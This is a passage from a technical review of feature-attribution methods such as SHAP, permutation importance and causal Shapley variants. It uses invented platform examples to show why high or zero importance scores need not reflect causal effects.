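The simplest method is to compute SHAP values for single features and add them up within each family. For a global ranking, the analyst should first add the signed values within the family for each case, then take the absolute value of each sum and average over cases. Taking absolute values before adding would ignore any cancellation within the family and favour large families.

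*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) objects to both Shapley methods, arguing that summing the members' Shapley values ignores how the members work together, and that merging them into one player ignores interactions inside the group. The Owen value, which *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes, is a compromise that divides credit first among groups and then among the features within each group.

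### When group Shapley and summed SHAP values agree

Jullum and colleagues prove that group Shapley values equal summed SHAP values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Their proof is for conditional SHAP. For marginal SHAP, the first condition is enough because the method does not account for dependence between features.

Summing feature scores within each family can give different results from group Shapley. Suppose a model adds 0.30 to a prediction only when three features are all known, two from the activity family and one from the text family. Shapley's formula gives each feature 0.10, so summing gives activity 0.20 and text 0.10, while group Shapley gives each family 0.15. A similar difference can arise in conditional SHAP when features are dependent. If the three features are exact copies of one another, summing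 gives activity two-thirds of the credit, while group Shapley splits it equally between the families.

Jullum and colleagues simulated ten normally distributed features, divided into three or five groups. For linear models, the gap between the methods widened as the correlation between features rose from 0 to 0.9. Adding products of features from different groups made no noticeable difference. When they fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87, the gap stayed small as long as the correlation between groups was low, so strong correlation within a group is not a problem in itself.

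In a non-linear model with interactions between groups, the gap was large even when all the features were independent. This result is harder to explain because each interaction involved only two features, and Au and colleagues show algebraically that two-way interactions between groups add the same amount to a group's score under both methods. The gap may therefore be partly numerical error, since Jullum and colleagues estimated the averages from 1,000 random draws.

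### How the methods perform on correlated groups

Au and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with three families of ten features. The first family carried a strong signal, the second was almost a copy of the first, and the third carried a weaker, unrelated signal. They trained a support vector machine, a flexible non-linear model, on 1,000 cases.

| Method | First family | Near-copy | Unrelated family |
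|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the family | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 |
| Shuffle everything else | 6.04 | 5.90 | 1.76 |
| Group Shapley, for accuracy | 4.12 | 4.01 | 1.54 |
| Retrain on the family alone | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.58 |
| Retrain without the family | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.01 |

When two families of features both carry the strongest signal, retraining without one of them gives that family a score of zero, because the model can get the signal from the other. Single correlated features have the same problem. Au and colleagues recommend refitting when groups are correlated, but an analyst needs both refitting scores to understand the result, one for the family alone and one for what it adds to the other features. Here the family is highly predictive alone but adds nothing to the rest, so it must be redundant.

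They also propose building the model one family at a time, each time adding the family that improves accuracy most. Over 100 random subsamples, the procedure started with the first family 46 times and its near-copy 54 times. It then always added the unrelated family, and added the other near-copy in only 15 runs.

In a second test, three families affected the outcome through the same formula and a fourth had no effect. All the methods ranked them correctly when the features were about equally correlated within every family. When the correlations differed, families with weaker internal correlation scored lower. With a random forest, the least correlated of the three influential families got on average less than half the permutation score of the most correlated. The forests tended to make their first split on features from the highly correlated family, including features that didn't affect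 the outcome. Scoring in groups couldn't correct this bias because the bias arose when the model was trained.

### The size and choice of groups

Larger groups of features tend to score higher. Verdinelli and Wasserman note that, in the population, adding a feature to a group can never lower its refitting score. The brand study has nine times as many visual features as timing features, so a higher score for visual content could partly reflect how many visual features the researchers created.

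Dividing by the number of features creates another problem. Au and colleagues simulated a group of six features, two of which mattered, and a group of two features, one of which mattered as much as each of those two. The larger group correctly scored about twice as high. Dividing by size would reverse the ranking, because the larger group has a larger share of useless features. Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023), in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, describe the same trade-off for scores built into random forests, where summing favours large groups, averaging penalises groups with only a few useful features, and taking the maximum counts only the best feature in each group.

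Analysts also have to decide whether to group features by meaning, such as activity or text, or by statistical dependence. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard and suggest trying several groupings. Grouping by meaning produces groups that readers can recognise, but features in different groups, such as activity counts and network position, may still be strongly correlated. Grouping by dependence reduces that correlation but can produce a cluster that mixes follower counts, past shares and posting hours, which is hard to name and harder to act on.

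Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that marginal and conditional group Shapley values are equal when the groups are independent. The group scores then also stay stable across models with similar predictions. Ordinary correlation does not always find such groups. In one of their simulations, seven variables formed three independent groups, but some of the relationships were curved. Clustering by correlation split the variables into six groups, while a measure that also detects curved relationships recovered the original three.

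When groups of features are correlated, a group's score can depend heavily on which other features the model includes. *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS–WISE photometric classification* (2026), an astronomy paper, reports a joint score of 0.0021 for three measures of an object's size, whose individual scores add up to 0.0007. The joint score rises to 0.1422 in a model without redshift, a measure of how far an object's light has shifted towards red. In a model of sharing, the score for network position could rise in the same way if researchers dropped the activity counts.

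Chamma and colleagues handle correlation between groups by predicting a group's features from those in all the other groups and shuffling only the part that the prediction misses. This method, like retraining the model without the group, gives a score close to zero when features in other groups nearly duplicate the group being scored.

Different methods can also rank the same groups differently. In the data on adolescents, Bosschieter and colleagues' method ranked tests of memory and reasoning third, while two permutation methods ranked them fifth and seventh. All three methods put personality and the group covering life events and trauma in the top two places, so the top of the ranking is better supported than the middle.

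### A confounder outside the data

Group scores measure association more stably, but they don't correct for an unrecorded common cause. Suppose an unrecorded interest in politics, U, with a variance of 1, drives both past shares and past likes. Each feature equals √0.9 × U plus independent noise with a variance of 0.1, so the two features again have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Future sharing is 2U plus noise, and neither feature affects it.

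A linear regression on this table gives weights of almost exactly (1, 1). The permutation scores are about 2 for each feature permuted separately and 7.6 for both together, as in Model A. Yet if the platform limited how much users could share and like this month, their sharing next month would not change. With normally distributed variables and slightly adjusted coefficients, a world in which past shares and likes do cause future sharing would produce the same table. Refitting and group Shapley can't distinguish the two worlds either, because both use only the recorded columns. Verdinelli and Wasserman warn that reading Shapley values as the effects of an intervention requires, above all, no unmeasured confounding.

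In an example with real data, Au and colleagues predicted people's self-reported conscientiousness from 1,821 features of smartphone use, grouped into five families. App use ranked first by every method. Its joint permutation score was 0.028, compared with 0.009 for overall phone use and almost zero for music, mobility and communication. Within app use, people who checked weather apps more often tended to be more conscientious. Au and colleagues suggest that conscientious people like to be prepared for bad weather. If so, conscientiousness leads people to check the forecast, and getting someone to check it would not make them more conscientious.

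## Theory: why a high score need not mark a cause, nor a zero score its absence

The examples below show how scores can differ from causal effects. Each example sets out the causes in a small invented world, derives a predictive model and computes the scores by hand. Every variable averages zero, and the traits and noise terms are independent of one another and normally distributed with a variance of 1. The models are the best that unlimited data could produce, so none of the errors come from small samples or poor training.

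### An unmeasured common cause

Suppose users' interest in a topic, Z, affects both how many posts about it they like and how many they later share. The platform records the likes and shares but not the interest:

past likes X = Z + noise

future shares Y = Z + separate noise.

X has a variance of 2, and its covariance with Y is 1, because interest is all they have in common. The best prediction of Y from X is therefore 0.5X, with a mean squared error of 1.5. Shuffling X raises the error to 2.5, so past likes have a permutation importance of 1.0. For a user with X = 2, the model predicts 1.0. The average prediction is zero and the model has no other features, so her SHAP value for past likes is also 1.0.

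Now suppose the platform makes the like button more prominent, and everyone's likes rise by one unit. The model forecasts 0.5 more shares per user, but sharing stays the same, because the formula for Y doesn't contain X. If likes did cause sharing (Y = 0.5X + noise with a variance of 1.5), the forecast would be right, but the data and scores would be the same, as in the earlier example of unrecorded interest in politics.

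If the platform recorded interest perfectly, the best model would be Y = Z, and past likes would score zero under permutation and marginal SHAP. Researchers more often have a rough proxy, such as the number of pages on the topic that a user follows. If the proxy is also Z + noise, the best model gives it and past likes a weight of one-third each, and the importance of past likes falls from 1.0 to 0.44. Ten such proxies, each with its own noise, would lower that importance to 0.03. But when columns share noise, as those from one activity log often do, they remove less of the confounding than the same number of columns with independent noise. Researchers cannot tell from the table whether a remaining score of 0.44 reflects a small effect of past likes or poor measurement of interest.

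### A mediator among the features

Suppose notifications make people spend more time on an app, and time on the app makes them post more:

time = notifications + noise

posts = time + noise.

One more unit of notifications raises posting by one unit. But if the table contains both notifications and time, the best model predicts posting from time alone, because notifications add no information once time is known. Notifications then score zero under both permutation importance and marginal SHAP, and retraining the model without them leaves its accuracy unchanged. If the analyst drops the time column, the best model gives notifications a weight of 1 and their permutation importance rises to 2, even though their effect on posting is the same in both analyses.

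Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, argues that flexible models also have this problem. Random forests and neural networks can give low scores to variables that are strongly correlated with the outcome and important in the causal system, because these models also use each variable to predict the outcome given all the other inputs. Vowels discloses having used such scores to look for important variables in earlier work, but now recommends that exploratory research either measure each variable's association with the outcome separately or use algorithms that search for causal diagrams consistent with the data.

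### A collider among the features

Suppose users report a post more often when it is toxic and when more people see it:

reports = toxicity + visibility + noise.

Toxicity and visibility are independent. An analyst has a sample of posts that human raters have scored for toxicity, and trains a model to predict those scores from reports and visibility. Subtracting visibility from reports leaves toxicity plus noise, so the best prediction is

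0.5 × (reports − visibility).

Visibility alone doesn't help predict toxicity in this world, but it has a permutation importance of 0.5, and a post with a visibility of 2 gets a marginal SHAP value of −1.0 for it. A reader might wrongly conclude that widely seen posts are less toxic. The model gives visibility a negative weight because reports are a collider. Among posts with equally many reports, those with large audiences tend to be less toxic, since the audience accounts for some of the reports. Adding visibility to a model that uses reports therefore lowers the mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.50.

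If the platform showed a post to fewer people, the post's reports would fall along with its visibility, and the difference between them would stay the same. The intervention would therefore change neither the post's toxicity nor the model's prediction. The SHAP value of −1.0 describes what happens to the prediction when someone edits the visibility column and leaves the reports column alone.

Features like visibility here are called suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need age to interpret a reading. The paper lists permutation importance and both versions of SHAP among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. In a discrimination audit, a high score for gender may likewise mean only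 that the model is removing gender-related variation from another feature.

Switching between marginal and conditional SHAP doesn't solve these problems. The table compares the two methods for one case from each world. The first row applies if the platform has recorded users' interest after all.

| Feature and case | Effect of one more unit on the outcome | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
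| Past likes (likes 2, interest 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Notifications (notifications 1, time 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Visibility (visibility 2, reports 3) | 0 | −1.0 | −0.25 |

Past likes get the same score as notifications under either version of SHAP, although only notifications affect the outcome. In both worlds, the feature is linked to the outcome only through the other column. But interest causes likes, whereas notifications cause time on the app, and neither version of SHAP takes the direction of causation into account.

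### Reverse causation and late measurement

Reports are the most important feature in the toxicity model, with a permutation importance of 1.5. But toxicity causes reports, so removing the report button would not make any post less toxic. Ewald and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where symptoms are associated with a disease but treating them does not affect it.

A related error occurs when researchers record a feature after the outcome. Suppose they study posts from January but download the authors' profiles in June. A post that spread widely in January will have brought its author new followers, so the June follower count partly records the post's success. If followers at the time of posting were unrelated to shares, and each unit of shares later brought one unit of followers, the June count would have a permutation importance of 1.0 and the January count would have none.

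Researchers can prevent this error by using only values from before the outcome, but this doesn't deal with common causes. In the first example, past likes come before future shares without affecting them. Time order can also mislead when people act in anticipation. Someone may follow hundreds of accounts the week before launching a campaign, and those follows will predict her burst of posts, although the plan to launch caused both.

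### Shuffling and impossible cases

The invented models were exactly correct for every combination of inputs. Real models are reliable only near their training data, and shuffling a correlated feature creates inputs far from that data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the analyst evaluate the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

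Hooker and Mentch tested the consequences on simulated data with ten features, whose true weights ranged from 0 to 1.5. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked them correctly. They then set the correlation between two features with a weight of 1 to 0.9. Linear regression still ranked the features correctly, but the forests and neural networks now ranked this pair above three other features with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

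A simpler simulation shows how forests make this mistake. The outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no influence on it but is strongly correlated with x₁, so in nearly all the training cases both values are high or both are low. Shuffling x₂ creates cases with a high x₁ and a low x₂. A tree has few or no training cases like these, so it predicts the average outcome of cases from either the high end or the low end of the data. The trees that use the low end predict too low a value, which raises the error and makes x₂ look important. With neural networks, the problem is instead that predictions for such cases vary widely from one training run to the next.

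Conditional permutation avoids most impossible cases because it swaps in only values that are plausible given the case's other features. Hooker and Mentch show that in a linear model this importance is twice the refitting score, so it counts only the part of a feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In Model A from the previous section, past shares and past likes each get a conditional importance of 0.38, compared with 2 under ordinary shuffling. A low conditional score can therefore mean either that the model barely uses a feature or that other features contain nearly the same information.

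Another option is to shuffle the feature, train a new model on the altered data and compare the two models' errors. When Hooker and Mentch tried this on hourly bike rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low after retraining. In their simulations, conditional permutation and the retraining methods agreed on the order of the features. These methods all take more computation than ordinary permutation because they require either another predictive model or a model of how the features depend on each other.

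This objection has gained support. Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on model reliance described earlier, also co-wrote *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) with Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues. They call unrestricted permutation flawed and propose a conditional version, as well as the use of knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the correlations among the real ones. Verdinelli and Wasserman are less optimistic. They describe a "Faustian bargain" in which a score can be made insensitive to correlation, but estimating it then requires predictions in regions with little data, which brings back the bias.

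None of these remedies makes the scores causal. In the examples above, conditional permutation still gives past likes a score of 1.0 when interest is unrecorded, and it still gives notifications a score of zero and visibility a score of 0.33.

### When a score implies an association

The visibility example shows that a non-zero score may not even indicate an association between the feature and the outcome. Ewald and colleagues work out what a non-zero score does imply for each of several methods. In the table, an "optimal" model has the lowest possible error, measured by either squared error or cross-entropy, a standard measure for predicted probabilities.

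| Method | What a non-zero score implies | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Association with the outcome | Among cases with the same outcome, the feature is independent of the other features |
| Training on the feature alone | Association with the outcome | Optimal model |
| Conditional permutation | Association given all the other features | None |
| Retraining without the feature | Association given all the other features | Both models optimal |
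| Conditional SAGE | Association given at least one set of other features, possibly empty | Optimal model |

These results apply to the exact scores, before sampling error. An analyst who uses conditional permutation also needs an accurate estimate of the conditional distribution. Ewald and colleagues could not give a clear rule for marginal SAGE values.

The condition for permutation importance rarely holds in platform data. Ewald and colleagues show what can happen without it, using an outcome that is pure noise with a variance of 1, and a feature x₁ with an exact copy x₂. The model x₁ − x₂ always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction. Shuffling x₁ stops the two terms from cancelling and raises the error from 1 to 3, so a feature unrelated to the outcome has an importance of 2. They found a similar effect in a linear model with interactions, trained on 7,000 simulated cases.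 The model explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the test data but contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ for two near-copies unrelated to the outcome. Both features received positive permutation scores.

Independent features aren't enough either. Suppose users share a post if it matches their politics or comes from a friend, but not both. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, knowing only one of them doesn't help predict sharing. Together they determine it, so shuffling either one makes the predictions no better than chance.

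A zero score is harder to interpret. With optimal predicted probabilities, a zero from conditional permutation or retraining means that the feature adds no information to the others. Permutation importance again needs extra assumptions about independence. With squared error, a feature can score zero even though it is associated with the outcome. If controversial posts get the same average number of shares as other posts but more often flop or go viral, controversy is related to the number of shares but scores zero, because it does not help a model predict the average.

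No score can show both whether a feature is associated with the outcome and whether it adds information beyond what all the other features provide. If researchers only want to know about the association, Ewald and colleagues suggest testing it directly, which is simpler than training a model and interpreting it.

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, define importance by what the best possible model could achieve, so the score does not depend on which model was fitted. Hospital administrators could use such a score to decide which patient data to collect. In the example where interest is unrecorded, past likes would still score as important because they improve the forecast.

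### The impossibility theorem

SHAP values can also mislead about how the model itself behaves. Suppose a user posts five times a day, a model predicts a 0.30 chance that she will share a link, and the average prediction is 0.20. If posts per day is the only feature, its SHAP value must be 0.10, because SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. But one model might predict a higher chance if she posted six times a day, while another predicts a lower one. Both can have the same average, since their predictions for users who post once or fifty times a day can offset this difference. The SHAP value is 0.10 in both models, so it doesn't indicate whether posting more would raise her prediction.

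Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turn this argument into a general theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in *PNAS* in 2024. The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness is another name for Shapley's efficiency property. Linearity here means that whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. Marginal SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method used mostly for neural networks.

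The theorem imagines an analyst who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near a particular case, such as "the prediction rises with this feature" and "it falls". Her test has a specificity, the worst-case chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and a sensitivity, the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. For any such test,

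specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, and no test based on the attribution can improve on that trade-off. The proof generalises the example of the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the case and any chosen attribution value. The model depends on only one feature, so the other features get no credit, by linearity, and completeness then fixes the credit of the feature it uses.

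The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the case, and that some of the baseline cases used to compute the attribution lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. The second is that the type of model can combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second assumption. Tree ensembles don't strictly meet it because they predict in steps, but the example with posts per day works just as well with steps.

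Bilodeau and colleagues tested how often the problem arises in real models, since a worst-case theorem can't show this. They trained neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images, then used several methods to judge whether raising a feature would raise the prediction and whether the prediction was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the prediction at the case being explained, sometimes did much better on the tables but not on the images.

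Several situations fall outside the theorem. In a linear model, SHAP correctly identifies the direction and size of each feature's influence. For very small changes in a feature, the slope gives the right answer in any smooth model. The theorem's assumptions also exclude features with only two values, such as whether a friend shared the link, and permutation importance, which isn't a complete and linear attribution of single predictions. Analysts can also change the input and rerun the model. In an example with ten features and a limit on how steeply the predictions can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of the sensitive models without any false alarms.

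Rerunning the model shows only how its predictions change. In the example with past likes, an analyst would correctly find that raising X by one unit raises the prediction by 0.5, even though actually raising X would not change sharing.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked formal proof that when features are collinear (almost interchangeable), no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models and complete. As shown earlier, accurate models can rely on past shares and past likes in different proportions, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. An analyst who wants a stable ranking can give up completeness and leave the two features unranked relative to each other, which is in effect what scoring them as a group does.

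### When a causal reading is valid

A predictive model can support causal conclusions under the right conditions. The clearest case involves the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw it, an analyst sets the feature to the same value x in every case, leaves the other columns alone, averages the predictions and repeats this for other values of x. Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this calculation has the same formula as a standard adjustment for confounding:

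average outcome if X is set to x = average over Z of E[Y | X = x, Z].

Here Z stands for the other features, and E[Y | X = x, Z] is the average outcome among cases with those values of X and Z, which a good model estimates. The plot then shows the causal effect of X if Z meets Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires Z to block every non-causal path between X and Y and to contain nothing that X affects. Zhao and Hastie say that a causal interpretation requires an accurate model, a causal diagram based on knowledge of the subject, and a suitable plot.

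In the invented worlds, the plot gives the right answers when the criterion holds. When the table includes interest, the plot for past likes is flat, which is correct because likes have no effect. When the table omits time on the app, the plot for notifications has a slope of 1, which is their effect. The plot is wrong if the table omits interest, which gives past likes a slope of 0.5, or includes reports, which gives visibility a slope of −0.5.

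Including a mediator changes which effect the score measures, rather than just biasing the estimate. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects on the model's output, which are the effects of changing one feature while the others keep their original values. When the table includes time on the app, zero is the correct direct effect of notifications. But a designer deciding whether to send fewer notifications needs the total effect, which includes the effect through time on the app.

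The model has to be accurate for the combinations of feature values that the intervention would create, which a good score on held-out cases doesn't guarantee. If heavy users receive nearly all the notifications, the data contain little evidence about what would happen if light users received as many, so the plot for light users depends on extrapolation. Conditional permutation doesn't help, because it avoids the combinations that the designer wants to know about.

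Researchers also can't confirm from the data that the table contains all the confounders, as the discussion of homophily showed. Sarpong and Commey write that attributions become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that hold even less often. Some newer attribution methods make those assumptions explicit by taking a causal diagram as an input.

Even with a correct diagram and a perfect model, one table of scores can't generally rank the total effects of all its features. Suppose notifications also affect posting directly:

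posts = time + 0.5 × notifications + noise.

The total effect of notifications on posting is 1.5, of which 1 works through time. The analyst has to leave time out of the model to estimate this total. To estimate the effect of time, which is 1, she has to keep notifications in, because they affect both time and posting. The best model without notifications gives time a weight of 1.25. A model with both gives time a weight of 1 and notifications a weight of 0.5, so time ranks first although notifications have the larger total effect.

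Permutation importance depends on how much a feature varies as well as on the size of its effect. Even if two features are unconfounded and have no mediators in the table, one with an effect of 0.5 per unit and a variance of 4 ranks above one with an effect of 1 per unit and a variance of 0.5. A platform that can change either feature by one unit would shift the outcome twice as much by changing the lower-ranked one.

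## Attribution methods that build in causal assumptions

The most common SHAP software calls marginal SHAP "interventional", which suggests that it already measures causes. The name comes from a dispute about how to fill in unknown features. Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper used marginal averages only as an approximation to conditional ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, 2019) argue that marginal averages are the right definition.

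Their argument is that a model's inputs cause its output, and an analyst can set those inputs at will. Typing a new value into one input leaves the others alone, so they should keep their overall distribution. In Pearl's notation, do(X = x) means setting X to x from outside, as opposed to observing that X equals x. The average output after someone sets the inputs in S is then

E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, other inputs drawn from the whole dataset)],

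which is the value function of marginal SHAP. Marginal SHAP therefore gives zero to any input that the model ignores, while conditional SHAP may not.

The argument is sound, but it concerns the causes of the model's output. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the algorithm's inputs, and they state that the output is not a property of the external world. In the earlier example with unrecorded interest, past likes had a marginal SHAP value of 1.0 because they change the forecast, not because they affect sharing. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, add that the equation amounts to assuming a flat causal graph. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and in a flat one no feature affects any other.

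### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use causal knowledge to restrict the order in which features are revealed. Ordinary Shapley values weight every order equally, whereas asymmetric ones give zero weight to any order that reveals an effect before its known cause, and equal weight to the rest. They use conditional averages, so a cause gets credit for everything it predicts about its effects, and the effects get credit only for what they add. The analyst doesn't need the whole causal graph, since a single known pair of cause and effect rules out half of the orders. The method doesn't satisfy Shapley's symmetry property but keeps the other three.

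Frye and colleagues tested asymmetric Shapley values on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, which include education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

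Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the equal weights and change the value function to

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

The formula for causal Shapley values looks like that of Janzing and colleagues, but do() refers to changing the features in the real world. Setting a feature therefore also changes the features it causes, but leaves the distribution of its own causes unchanged. All four Shapley properties still hold.

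To use the method, an analyst has to put groups of features in causal order and state, for each group, whether its members are associated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) requires the same information. Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with obesity and sleep apnoea. Changing a person's weight affects the apnoea if each condition worsens the other, but not if a genetic predisposition causes both. Asymmetric values with conditional averages are the same in both cases.

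Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on a model of bike rentals, using one day in October 2012 and one in December, both about 13 degrees. Marginal SHAP attributed both forecasts to temperature, in almost identical explanations. Asymmetric Shapley values put most of the weight on the season, and causal Shapley values divided the credit between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find this division the most natural, but there is no independent measure in the rental data of how the credit should be divided.

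They also found that asymmetric values can be unstable. Suppose a model predicts 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present. Each feature gets a credit of 0.25 when the prediction is 1. If the analyst declares that one feature precedes the other, the credits change to 0 for the earlier feature and 0.5 for the later one, even if the earlier feature has no causal effect on the later one.

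### cc-Shapley and the breakfast example

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, set out to remove collider bias, the false association that arises when an analyst holds a common effect fixed. In their main example, a patient takes a blood glucose test for diabetes but has eaten breakfast against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, whatever they ate.

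Ordinary Shapley values nevertheless suggest that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely. For a patient with a reading of 130, the equation gives a probability of diabetes of 99 per cent if her carbohydrate intake was 20, 21 per cent if it was 60, and below 0.1 per cent if it was 100. The probability falls because a large breakfast explains the high reading without diabetes.

cc-Shapley, short for causal context Shapley, separates the feature being scored from its context, which consists of the other features known so far. The analyst observes the scored feature but sets the context from outside. The importance of feature X_j in context S is

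E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

and the cc-Shapley value is the average of this difference over all contexts, with the usual Shapley weights. Y here is the real outcome, not the model's output.

The analyst scores breakfast in two contexts. With nothing else known, carbohydrate intake is unrelated to diabetes, so its importance is zero. In the other context, the analyst imagines overwriting the number on the glucose meter. The new number depends on neither breakfast nor diabetes, so knowing breakfast still adds no information about diabetes, and its importance is again zero. Glucose keeps a positive score because it is informative alone and more informative once the analyst can subtract the contribution of breakfast, and that improvement now counts towards glucose.

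The same reasoning applies to any graph. Collider bias arises through the arrows that point into a common effect, and setting a variable from outside deletes those arrows. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature scores zero if no open path connects it to the outcome in the graph. Both the proof and the method assume that the graph is correct and that there are no hidden confounders. The scores no longer add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, and calculating them exactly requires two fitted models for every feature in every context.

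In one test, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and measured how one feature's coefficient changed when they added another as context. When the added feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient substantially, but setting it left the coefficient almost unchanged. An algorithm called DirectLiNGAM inferred the causal graphs from the data, which is possible when the relationships are linear and the noise isn't normally distributed.

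In a second simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values gave it a negative score because two blood sugar measurements acted as colliders. cc-Shapley restored the positive sign. Martin and Haufe also applied the method to real measurements of eight proteins. One protein had a slight positive association with the target, and its scores were mixed or negative under ordinary Shapley values but positive under cc-Shapley. They compared these scores against each protein's individual association with the target, not against a measured effect of changing the protein.

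### The three methods on the invented platforms

The earlier examples of likes, notifications and reports show what these methods measure when the analyst has the right causal graph. In the first row, the platform has recorded users' interest.

| Feature and case | Effect of one more unit on the outcome | Asymmetric Shapley | Causal Shapley | cc-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past likes (likes 2, interest 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
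| Notifications (notifications 1, time 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Visibility (visibility 2, reports 3) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Reports (same post) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Unlike marginal and conditional SHAP, asymmetric and causal Shapley values distinguish notifications, which have an effect, from past likes, which do not. cc-Shapley gives the two features the same score because it sets the other features from outside but only observes the one being scored, and past likes still carry information about interest. Martin and Haufe allow this deliberately. In the breakfast example, they want a score that reflects how informative glucose is, but do-Shapley, which sets the scored feature from outside too, gives glucose a score of zero because changing the reading would not change whether the patient has diabetes.

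Causal Shapley values still penalise visibility because their value function averages the model's output, and the model subtracts visibility from reports. Martin and Haufe report the same failure for a breakfast feature. All three methods also credit reports, which are an effect of toxicity, not a cause. Asymmetric and causal Shapley values can't avoid this kind of error because their credits must add up to 0.5, the gap between this post's prediction and the average, even though neither feature affects toxicity.

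### Causal SHAP and learned graphs

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate the causal graph from data so that the analyst doesn't have to draw it. They use the PC algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if a statistical test indicates that the pair is independent given some set of other variables. It then infers the direction of some of the remaining links from the pattern of colliders. A second algorithm, IDA, uses regressions to estimate the strength of each link, averaging over the graphs that fit the data equally well.

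Causal SHAP computes Shapley values with a do() value function based on a learned causal graph. It then multiplies each feature's Shapley value by the feature's share of the total estimated causal effects and rescales the results to sum to the prediction gap. A feature with no causal path to the outcome in the learned graph gets a score of zero, even if the model relies on it heavily.

Ng and colleagues first simulated data in which lung cancer risk depends on smoking and stress. Smoking and stress also cause coffee drinking, which has no effect on the risk. The PC algorithm recovered the correct graph from these data. As a benchmark, they applied ordinary SHAP to a table containing only the true causes.

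| Feature | Benchmark | Causal SHAP | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Coffee | none | 0 | 1.95 |

In a second simulation, diet and sleep affected cardiovascular risk only through body mass index. Causal SHAP had the smallest overall error of the six methods, but it underestimated both indirect causes. It scored sleep at 2.24 instead of 3.64 and diet at 0.24 instead of 0.55.

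The evidence from real data is much weaker. Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of importance and measured how quickly its predictions improved. On data about irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 on a standard measure of accuracy and the next best method scored 0.8589. On colorectal cancer data, the scores were 0.6271 and 0.6263. The standard deviations over five runs were between 0.015 and 0.024, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Methods also score well on this test if they rank predictive features highly, whether or not those features are causes.

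### FADO

FADO doesn't explain a predictive model at all. It takes a table of observational data and estimates, for each feature,

(E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]) / (standard deviation of Y),

where X is measured in standard deviations from its average. This is the total effect on the outcome of moving the feature from one standard deviation below average to one above.

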